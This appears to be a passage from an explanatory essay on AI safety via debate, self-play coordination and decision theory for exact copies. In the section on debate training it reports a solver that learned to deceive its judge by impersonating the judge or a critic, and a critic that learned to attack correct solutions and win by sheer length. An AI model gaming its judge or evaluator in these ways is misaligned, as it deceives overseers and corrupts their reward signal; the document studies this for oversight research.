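*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and says that no interval contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one interval, but he would have to factor the number to say which. He can only guess which interval to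 challenge, and after many rounds of splitting the one he chose, he will almost certainly have reached an interval where her claim is true.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, a debater repeatedly picks a plausible subclaim that would support the answer and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false claims to build on.

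The judge can't reject every long argument in which the opponent claims to suspect a hidden flaw, because a dishonest opponent can make the same claim about a long honest argument. Checking a few steps is unlikely to distinguish the two, because almost every step in the dishonest argument is also correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is short or because only many flaws together could overturn it.

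The PSPACE theorem is still correct, but it describes the equilibrium of a game in which every strategy is available. Real copies can use only strategies they can compute, and in that more limited game lying may be the best move.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) changes the rules so that the honest copy can win with limited computation. Alice writes out her complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob may challenge any one step, and the judge checks only that step.

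*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the version for steps on which human judgments vary. At each step Alice states the probability of a "yes", and the copies jointly generate a random number that settles the answer, so neither can steer it. If Bob objects, the judge samples that step repeatedly and compares the average with Alice's figure. When the correct answer to the whole question is "yes", Alice has a strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3, whatever Bob does. More generally, the copy arguing for the correct answer always has the higher expected payoff, even if it is limited to polynomial time and its opponent is not.

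The theorem requires the argument to be "*K*-Lipschitz", meaning that if the probability of every human judgment shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K*δ. The number of samples the judge needs grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. The constants are so large that even *K* = 1 requires well over ten million samples, so the theorem shows that the method is possible in principle but not that it is practical.

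Alice bears the larger burden. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-checkable version of an argument can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. For a piece of software, Alice would have to document how every part works and answer every plausible objection in advance.

### Making the opponent estimate

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes back to splitting claims but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She earns points when Bob's probabilities in successive rounds are inconsistent and she has correctly said whether he was too high or too low. In the last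 round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither copy can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and she earns little. If she repeats the trick at the next level, he is off by about one point.

Honest arguments now need to be stable. A split of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. One example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of them did, a quarter of those would have to be mistaken to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If 50 out of 99 did, one mistake among those 50 is enough, so ρ is 50.

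For a debate of depth *d*, the theorem has two parts:

- If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up, and her splits are ρ-stable, she has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to *s*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. Here *s* is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is an error that Bob can reduce with more computation.

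If Alice is right half the time, she therefore gets little more than half of what she could secure by being honest, so her best strategy is to be right almost always. Bob's computation grows polynomially with the length of the question but exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, so each split must have few subclaims. The second part doesn't depend on stability. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, Alice loses, which makes the method less useful but not less safe. The original proof defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

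This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply to it. The payoff difference that is supposed to teach honesty can also be very small. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, honest play guarantees Alice only 1/256 of a point, while she can win or lose up to 1 point in the last round alone.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removes some of these weaknesses. In its protocol, Alice says which subclaims are true. Bob can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or he can pick a subclaim at random and continue from there. If Alice falsely claims that two thirds of the studies support the drug, at least a quarter of the subclaims she lists must be false, so a random pick exposes her with probability at least 1/4. Over *d* levels the probability is at least 1/ρ^*d*, and Bob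 is nearly certain to catch her if the debate is repeated enough times. With 99 studies at each of three levels, he needs a few hundred debates instead of 970,299 checks.

Honesty is then a dominant strategy for both copies, meaning that it is best whatever the other does, on each question and not just on average. That should make training easier, because neither copy has to predict the other to find its best strategy. But Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can find flaws with substantially fewer than ρ^*d* queries. Such a protocol therefore can't make a debate efficient when the argument depends on a few fragile steps, which supports Barnes and Christiano's suspicion.

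### Do judges find the truth?

None of these theorems covers how well people judge, and as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) observes, exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two instances of Claude Opus 4.5, one assigned to each statement, and chose again. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. In consultancy, where a single instance argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after).

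This is evidence that the true side has a modest advantage, since guessing would give 50 percent. A weighted vote of several judges reached 65.3 percent accuracy. Results were mixed when language models served as judges. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a model judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with it. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones was 7 to 16 points higher than with consultancy. The other two showed no benefit. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked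 the criticism instead of just summarising it. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In theory, debate works by splitting an argument into smaller parts over many rounds, so a gain that comes entirely from one critique is little evidence for or against that theory.

Older experiments also had mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped mainly when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, and did not consistently help when everyone had the same information.

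### Have trained debaters reached the equilibrium?

Most of these debaters were not trained to debate, so their behaviour is weak evidence about equilibrium play. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is an early exception. The most informative training experiment is in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic, while a weaker, fixed model judged them. If the solver received a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*.

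Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one, and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

Kenton and colleagues also paired solvers and critics from slightly different points in training. After about 40 percent of the run, neither side was clearly improving, and their strategies were not clearly cycling. This suggests that training had settled, but not that it had reached an equilibrium. In Go, for example, opponents from the same training run shared a blind spot that only a separately trained attacker exposed.

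Training had not made both sides honest either. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned to attack almost all of them because it got more reward when the judge rejected them. In earlier runs with no length limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach players to exploit the judge like this unless designers restrict them. However, a critic in their game usually loses if it confirms a correct solution, whereas under the 2018 rules neither copy has to oppose a correct answer. The critic's dishonesty therefore doesn't refute the original prediction.

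It is also unclear how much the contest itself contributes. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but optimising the critic brought no significant further gain. With only 28 questions, though, a small gain could have gone unnoticed. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs suggest the opposite, since debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic.

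Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's reward stayed near or below zero. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training. But their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and often produced subclaims unrelated to the claim they were splitting. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a prover that cannot break down its own argument, so these runs don't show whether more capable copies would learn to play honestly.

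## What does self-play find when the players' interests are not opposed?

Go, two-player poker and debate are all two-player zero-sum games, and the guarantees for self-play depend on that. In other games, self-play may still reach a Nash equilibrium, but there may be many equilibria with different payoffs. A strategy from one equilibrium may fail with a partner who is playing a different one, so an agent can do very well with its own copies but very badly with everyone else.

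### Why the guarantees lapse

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can safely use its strategy from any equilibrium. Two agents that have each learned an equilibrium strategy therefore lose nothing by having trained separately.

Suppose that two robots meet head-on, and each can swerve to its left or its right. Both get 1 if they choose the same side, and 0 if they choose different sides and crash. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria, but the robots crash if each follows a different one. Self-play settles on a side at random, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses an example like this.

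Some equilibria are also worse than others. Suppose the robots get only 1/2 when both swerve right. They would do better if both swerved left, but if a robot's copy swerves left less than a third of the time, the robot's best reply is to swerve right. Self-play that starts below that threshold tends to end at the worse equilibrium.

Repetition creates many more equilibria. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each copy 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting alone gives the defector 3. Suppose that after each round, another round follows with probability δ. It is an equilibrium for both copies to always defect, since neither gains by changing alone. If δ is at least 1/2, it is also an equilibrium for both to cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good. Each copy then expects a total of 2/(1 − δ), which is at least the 3 + δ/(1 − δ) it would expect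 from defecting at once.

As Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, the "folk theorems" of game theory allow a vast variety of equilibria in repeated games, so a player still has to work out which one to play. Game theorists call this equilibrium selection. Even for very intelligent players, it is harder when they prefer different equilibria, as two bargainers usually do.

Regret minimisation doesn't solve the problem, because outside two-player zero-sum games it guarantees only that average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium, and requires only that no player would gain by committing in advance to a single move. Measuring exploitability doesn't reveal the problem, since each of the robots' conventions is an equilibrium. Researchers therefore measure cross-play by pairing agents from separate training runs and comparing their scores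 with those each agent gets when paired with its own copy.

### The lever game and other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers to illustrate the problem. Two players who cannot communicate each choose a lever. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9, but only if both players choose the same one. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and the copies then earn 1 every time. Agents from separate runs have usually settled on different levers. About one pair in nine matches, so the average payoff is 0.11.

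If the levers have no labels, two strangers cannot tell the nine apart, so they can reliably choose the same lever only by choosing the tenth. Ordinary self-play never chooses the tenth, because copies can score higher by agreeing on one of the nine.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, changes what the agent trains for. It looks for the pair of strategies π¹ and π² that maximises

E[*J*(π¹, φ(π²))],

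where *J* is the score and φ is a relabelling of the game, picked at random from all those that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. In practice, each copy trains on its own shuffled version of the game, so the two cannot settle on an arbitrary label. In the lever game, shuffling mixes up the nine equal levers and leaves the tenth in place. If each copy chooses the tenth lever with probability *p*, the expected payoff is

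0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9.

The expected payoff is 0.11 when the copies never choose the tenth lever (*p* = 0) and 0.9 when they always do (*p* = 1), and it never exceeds 0.9 in between. Copies trained with other-play therefore learn to choose the tenth lever in every run.

However, this works only if the partner's developer also used other-play. An other-play agent paired with an ordinary self-play agent earns nothing in the lever game. Hu and colleagues argued that if both developers use other-play, neither can do better with another training method.

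Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in this argument, which assumes that only one strategy maximises the other-play score. Suppose two players try to pick the same one of two equal levers in each of two rounds, and see each other's first choice before making the second. If they match by luck in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. The two rules score equally well however the levers are labelled, but a player who repeats won't match one who switches. Developers could agree in advance on how to break such ties, but other-play was meant to make arbitrary conventions like this unnecessary.

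People often coordinate by using labels. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both head for the same landmark. Language models can use labels too, but *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) found that the models often defend opposite conventions as the "natural" one.

### Conventions in Hanabi

Researchers have studied conventions most closely in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players must play the cards of each colour in order, but they can see only their partners' cards. They can give a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Partners who share a convention can use a hint to convey more than its literal meaning.

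Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents by self-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies but only 2.52 when paired with one another. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Because Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, other-play could remove many of these codes, and it raised the average score between different agents to 15.32.

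Later methods almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. In off-belief learning, agents interpret earlier moves as if a fixed reference strategy had produced them, which prevents private codes from building up. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player games, agents trained this way scored 22.71 with their copies and 22.50 in cross-play, while agents trained with other-play scored 23.98 and 17.36.

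*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) then found that ordinary policy-gradient training was enough if it included a large reward for randomness. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, with the first three rows from Hu and colleagues and the rest from Forkel and colleagues.

| Training method | With own copy | Cross-play |
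|---|---|---|
| Self-play, 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play, 2020 | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play plus a card-prediction task, 2020 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, 2021 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Policy gradient, little randomness, 2025 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Policy gradient, more randomness, 2025 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

With four players, the extra randomness raised cross-play from 0.31 to 24.10.

A game with three moves shows why rewarding randomness during training helps. Both players earn 2 if they both play the first move or both play the second, −2 if one plays each, and 1 if either plays the third. Self-play settles on the first or second move, so agents from separate runs average 0 when paired. With enough reward for randomness, a copy's partner is no more likely to play the first move than the second, so the third move has the highest average payoff. After training, developers remove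 the randomness by having the agent always play its most likely move, which is now the third, so every pair earns 1.

Forkel and colleagues proved that in any fully cooperative game of this kind, if the reward for randomness is high enough, an idealised form of the training always reaches the same strategy, whatever its starting point. This strategy treats interchangeable moves alike. The reward for randomness has the same kind of damping effect that stops strategies from cycling in zero-sum games.

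However, that strategy may be poor. In another small game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, give up points to show Bob the pet, or quit and take 1 point. Without a convention for the light, the best plan is to show the pet. If that takes away 3 points, training with a lot of randomness finds this plan. If it takes away 8, showing the pet still leaves 2, but Bob guesses too erratically during training for Alice to gain by it, so she learns to quit. In the cooperative card game Yokai, training closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only at levels of randomness that prevented the agents from learning to play well.

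Most cross-play tests pair agents trained with the same code, whereas real partners would be trained with different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) compared 11 versions of other-play in Yokai, with different network designs and training details. Agents averaged 4.85 points when paired across versions and 4.89 when paired within a version, so the usual test was adequate, at least for this method and this game.

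Separate training runs can all arrive at a convention that differs from the one people use. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Hanabi agents trained with extra randomness, whose training runs had done this. The agents scored 24.43 in cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs, but only 11.64 with bots that had learned from human games and 4.41 with a bot that follows a written convention popular among human players.

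Chirra and colleagues then gave language models the written convention and had them write programs that play Hanabi. The best program scored 20.25 with the bot that follows the convention, while the bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. The researchers next trained a neural network by self-play, with a penalty for departing from such a program's moves. The network scored 24.14 in cross-play and 21.97 with the bot. Programs written by language models also have the best cross-play results in Yokai and in the cooking game Overcooked V2, although Chirra and colleagues note that knowledge the models share from their training may help with coordination.

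### Diplomacy among strangers

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk to each other. The seven scores always add up to the same total, but two players can gain together at a third's expense, so the two-player guarantee doesn't apply. An attack often needs support from an ally, and the supporting order must match the attacker's move exactly.

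*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, an ordinary zero-sum game, DORA averaged 78 percent against top human players after an adjustment for luck. But as in Go, it could still be exploited, and an agent trained specifically against it won about 90 percent of the time.

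In the seven-player game, equal players would each average 14.3 percent. One DORA agent among six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, scored 11.0 percent, but one SearchBot among six DORA agents scored 1.1 percent. DORA's strategy was therefore strong only among its own copies. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA a second time. One agent from one run scored 3.2 percent among six agents from the other, and 7.5 percent when the runs were swapped, so even two runs of the same method had apparently led to incompatible equilibria.

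In a later tournament, each game had one program and six people. DORA averaged 13 percent and ranked 32nd among the 43 participants who had played at least five games. First place went to a new agent, Diplodocus-High, with 27 percent, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. During its self-play, each player maximised

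*u*(π) − λ KL(π, τ),

where *u* is the expected score and τ is a strategy that imitates human games. As in the "magnet" method for zero-sum games, the second term penalises distance from a fixed strategy, but here the magnet is human play. The size of the penalty varied, so the agent learned to deal with people who play more or less predictably, while keeping its own penalty small. The error margins are too wide to show that it was better than the best humans, but its lead over DORA was large.

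Self-play without human data can still succeed outside two-player zero-sum games. It has produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, where players have little opportunity to cooperate. It has trouble in Diplomacy and Hanabi because players need to cooperate and can do so in many incompatible ways.

### Copies that share one payoff

Private conventions do no harm if an agent only meets its own copies. Developers often train a team of agents with one set of weights and a common reward. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues studied what such training can find in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022).

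Emmons and colleagues studied games in which the players are interchangeable and all receive the same payoff. A shared strategy is locally optimal if no small change, made by all the copies together, would raise that payoff. The researchers proved that every such strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so even a large change by one copy alone cannot raise the payoff.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that *n* copies share a locally optimal strategy, but one of them could raise the payoff by *g* by switching to some move. Let every copy shift a small probability ε towards that move. The chance that exactly one copy changes its action is about *n*ε, which adds about *n*ε*g* to the expected payoff. The chance that two or more change is of order ε², so when ε is small enough, any harm from that is smaller than the gain. The shared shift therefore raises the expected payoff, which contradicts local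 optimality.

The result still holds approximately when the copies' payoffs are nearly equal or when training stops slightly short of the optimum. It means a developer who has trained a team this far cannot improve it by retraining one member. But changing two members in different ways may still help.

Suppose two identical self-driving taxis have to serve two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. If both follow a rule that picks the work group with probability *p*, they choose different groups with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = 1/2, where they choose different groups half the time and earn 1.5 on average. When one taxi tosses a fair coin, the other's choice doesn't affect that average, so it is an equilibrium for both to toss a coin. Sending one taxi to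 each group would earn 2, but would require the taxis to use different strategies.

The coin toss is also unstable. If one taxi starts choosing work 60 percent of the time, the other can raise the average to 1.6 by always choosing home, and the first then does best by always choosing work. Emmons and colleagues proved that, apart from certain degenerate games, a locally optimal shared strategy that involves randomness stops being optimal once the players can make small changes separately. In games with random payoffs, the best shared strategy they found involved randomness, and was therefore unstable, in 36 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the game's size.

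Sometimes copies do better by all choosing the same action than by trying to choose differently. Suppose ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If each chooses *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, exactly one chooses *b* only 39 percent of the time, so the best shared strategy is for all of them to choose *a*.

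A difference in what copies observe can solve the problem. If one taxi has an odd number and the other an even one, both can follow the rule "odd numbers go to work" and succeed every time. Without numbers, if they can see each other's tosses, they can toss coins until the results differ. The chance that they are still tied after *k* rounds is 1/2^*k*.

### One player who forgets

The same problem arises for a single dispatcher who sends out the first taxi, forgets having done so, and then sends out the second without knowing which it is. The dispatcher has to use the same rule both times and, like the two taxis, can earn no more than 1.5. In game theory, a player who loses information it once had has imperfect recall. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses the term "absentmindedness" for the special case in which a player cannot tell whether it has been in the same situation before. The earlier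 agent that could not tell a simulation from reality is another example.

Modelling copies as one player with imperfect recall also shows how hard it is to find their best shared strategy. According to *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025), finding the best strategy with imperfect recall is NP-hard even for a single player, so no known method is fast in every case. With perfect recall, a single player's best strategy can be found in polynomial time. Training a large team is therefore unlikely to guarantee the best shared strategy, which makes a result about local optima more useful than it might seem.

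The standard example is the absent-minded driver. In the version in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), a driver gets home by taking the second of two exits, but cannot remember at either exit whether they have already passed one. Getting home is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. A driver who always exits leaves too early, and one who always continues misses both exits, so any plan without randomness earns 0. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the chance of getting home is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 1/4 when *p* = 1/2. This is half the taxis' success rate, because only one of the two ways of choosing differently, continuing and then exiting, leads home.

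Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who introduced the problem in the 1990s, noticed that the driver may want to abandon this plan on the road. Under the plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second half the time, so any exit the driver comes to is the first with probability 2/3. If the driver now adopts a new *p* for this exit and any later one, the chance of getting home seems to be

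(2/3)*p*(1 − *p*) + (1/3)(1 − *p*).

This is 1/3 at *p* = 1/2 but rises to 3/8 at *p* = 1/4. But a driver who used *p* = 1/4 from the start would get home only 3/16 of the time.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in 1997 that the driver controls only the choice at the current exit and should treat the other choice as fixed. The driver is at the first exit with probability 2/3 and, after continuing from there, would take the next exit half the time, so continuing succeeds with probability 1/3. Exiting succeeds if this is the second exit, which also has probability 1/3. The driver therefore has no reason to change the plan, just as neither taxi gains by abandoning the coin toss alone. The two calculations differ in whether a change of mind at one exit also changes what the driver does at the other. If a separate copy makes the choice at each exit, the calculations differ in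 whether one copy's decision should count as a decision for both.

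## Should an agent cooperate with an exact copy of itself?

Both of the driver's choices serve one goal, but when two copies have conflicting interests, it matters even more whether one copy's decision counts as a decision for both. The simplest case is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two exact copies of one agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. As before, each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose each copy cares only about its own payoff, both receive the same inputs, and their program contains no randomness. They will then make the same move. Philosophers and game theorists have disagreed for decades about whether this is a reason to cooperate.

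### The argument for cooperating

The psychologist Anatol Rapoport put forward an argument for cooperation in 1966. According to Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rapoport did not press it strongly and later supported a different solution. In Howard's version, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Row and Column are both completely rational, and each knows this about the other.
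2. The game is symmetric, so they face the same problem.
3. Rational players who face the same problem reach the same answer, as two good students do when they work out the same sum.
4. So whatever Row decides, Column will decide too.
5. If both cooperate, Row gets 2. If both defect, Row gets 1.
6. Row should therefore cooperate.

A program without randomness gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. For exact copies, this simpler fact can replace the first three steps, so the copies need not be rational.

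The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the argument famous in magazine columns in 1983. His *Metamagical Themas* (1985) calls players superrational if they are rational, count on one another to be rational, count on one another to count on this, and so on. Such players know they will all reason their way to the same move, so each only has to work out which move would be best for itself if everyone made that move.

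Hofstadter invited twenty friends to play one round against each of the others for real money. Each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. Some of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to superrationality. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to list him as a defector.

One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, came close to the superrational argument. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed the others were like him, and so expected six or seven of them to cooperate. He calculated that he would earn more by defecting. Hofstadter objects that Buresh used his own mind to predict the others but then treated his final decision as unconnected to theirs. The experiment doesn't test how superrational players should act, because the friends had no assurance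 that the others were superrational.

### The argument for defecting

Row gets 1 more by defecting whatever Column does, and this is true whether Column is a stranger or a copy. The philosopher David Lewis defended defection even between perfect copies by comparing the game with a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

In Newcomb's problem, a player sees $1,000 in a transparent box next to a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Players who take only the closed box nearly always find the million. But the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, so taking the $1,000 as well can't change what is in it.

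In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) describes two prisoners who may each take $1,000, and who each get $1 million if and only if the other leaves theirs. If both leave the $1,000, they get $1 million each, and if both take it, they get $1,000 each. If only one takes it, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the other prisoner fills the role of the predictor in Newcomb's problem. A good way to predict what someone will do is to watch a replica of them in the same situation, and a copy in the next cell is such a replica. Nobody has to use the copy's choice as a prediction, and it can come before or after the player's own choice, as long as neither affects the other.

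Lewis concludes that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, and that the rational choice in both is to take the $1,000, however sure the players are that they will decide alike. But anyone who would leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem can use the same comparison to argue for cooperating. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, accepts the comparison only for some Prisoner's Dilemmas. It is strongest for exact copies, because each copy's choice perfectly predicts the other's. Philosophers still disagree about the answer. In a 2020 survey cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 percent favoured taking both boxes and 31.2 percent favoured taking one.

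### Three decision theories

Two of the main theories of rational choice differ here only in which probability they use. Write *u*(*a*, *s*) for Row's payoff when Row plays *a* and Column plays *s*. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), Row should choose the move with the highest value of

*V*(*a*) = Σ*ₛ* P(*s* | *a*) *u*(*a*, *s*),

where P(*s* | *a*) is the probability that Column plays *s*, given that Row plays *a*. Under causal decision theory (CDT), Row's move counts only for what it causes. Since it has no effect on Column's, Row should use the same probabilities for Column's move whichever move it is considering:

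*U*(*a*) = Σ*ₛ* P(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*).

Row knows that the copies will make the same move, so *V* is 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and EDT favours cooperation. *U* is 1 higher for defecting, whatever probability Row gives to each of Column's moves, so CDT favours defection. Even if a copy that follows CDT is certain that both will defect and get 1 each, it calculates that cooperating would have earned it 0.

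CDT's defenders distinguish producing a good outcome from merely producing evidence of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a good decision as one that "aims for the good and not just signs of the good".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), in 2017. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* presents the family of theories it belongs to. Under FDT, an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks what would happen if that procedure gave a different output. Two copies run the same procedure, so both moves change together. Row therefore compares its payoff of 2 if both cooperate with its payoff of 1 if both defect, and cooperates.

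EDT and FDT lead to the same move here for different reasons, and they can lead to different choices in other cases. Suppose that a gene makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence that a person has the gene, so on a simple reading of EDT, a person should abstain. Some defenders of EDT reply that people who already notice the desire to smoke learn nothing more about their genes from smoking. Under CDT and FDT, a person who enjoys smoking should smoke, because neither the act nor the procedure that selects it affects who has the gene. Under FDT, a correlation between two agents matters only if it arises because their decision procedures are related.

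FDT requires an agent to work out what would be true if its program gave a different output on the same input. That output is a mathematical fact, and nobody has found a generally accepted way to reason about what would be true if such a fact were different. Exact copies are the easiest case, since it is clear that the two copies' choices both depend on the program.

### What would have happened otherwise?

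Step 4 of the argument supports "if Row cooperates, Column cooperates", but it is less clear that it supports "if Row were to cooperate, Column would too".

Suppose that both copies in fact defect. To imagine Row cooperating instead, one must give up either the match between the copies or Column's actual move. If only Row's move changes, Column still defects and the copies no longer match. If the change is to whatever in the shared program led to defection, Column cooperates too.

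Causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) disagree about what an agent's decision affects when it plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose two clocks of the same make both show noon. Pushing one clock's hands forward would leave the other at noon, but if the manufacturer had given this model a faster mechanism, both clocks would be ahead. An agent that follows CDT treats its decision like the push, which affects only one clock, while an agent that follows FDT treats it like the change of mechanism, which affects both.

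The philosopher John Leslie favors cooperation. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), he imagines a perfectly symmetric universe in which he meets a mirror-image double who always moves exactly as he does. When he throws a stone at a bird, the double throws one too. Leslie grants that he doesn't cause the second throw, but he says he ensures it, which he considers just as good as causing it if the goal is to kill a bird.

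Leslie also attacks the dominance argument, using the example of an actor who watches a prisoner and tries to copy every move, so that the prisoner's choice has a real causal effect on the actor's. In a table of the four outcomes, confessing still looks better in each column, but it would be foolish to confess. The table alone therefore doesn't justify confessing. But Lewis also explicitly assumes that neither player's choice affects the other's. The actor example breaks that assumption, so it doesn't show that a link without causation, like the one between a prisoner and their double, should count in the same way.

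Hofstadter compares the players to children doing arithmetic. A schoolgirl who works out that 507 divided by 13 is 39 can be sure that a competent schoolboy far away will also get 39, without any "sympathetic magic" between them. This supports the claim that rational players will make the same choice, but neither child can make the answer 49 by preferring it. Hofstadter concedes that the word "choose" is misleading, because the players have to work out which choice is rational. If it is defection, they will all correctly defect. An argument for cooperation must also show that rational players take into account that their choices will match, which defenders of CDT deny. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, is also wary of circular reasoning about one's own choices, and proposes a principle that limits how agents may use predictions of those choices.

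### Binmore's charge of fallacy

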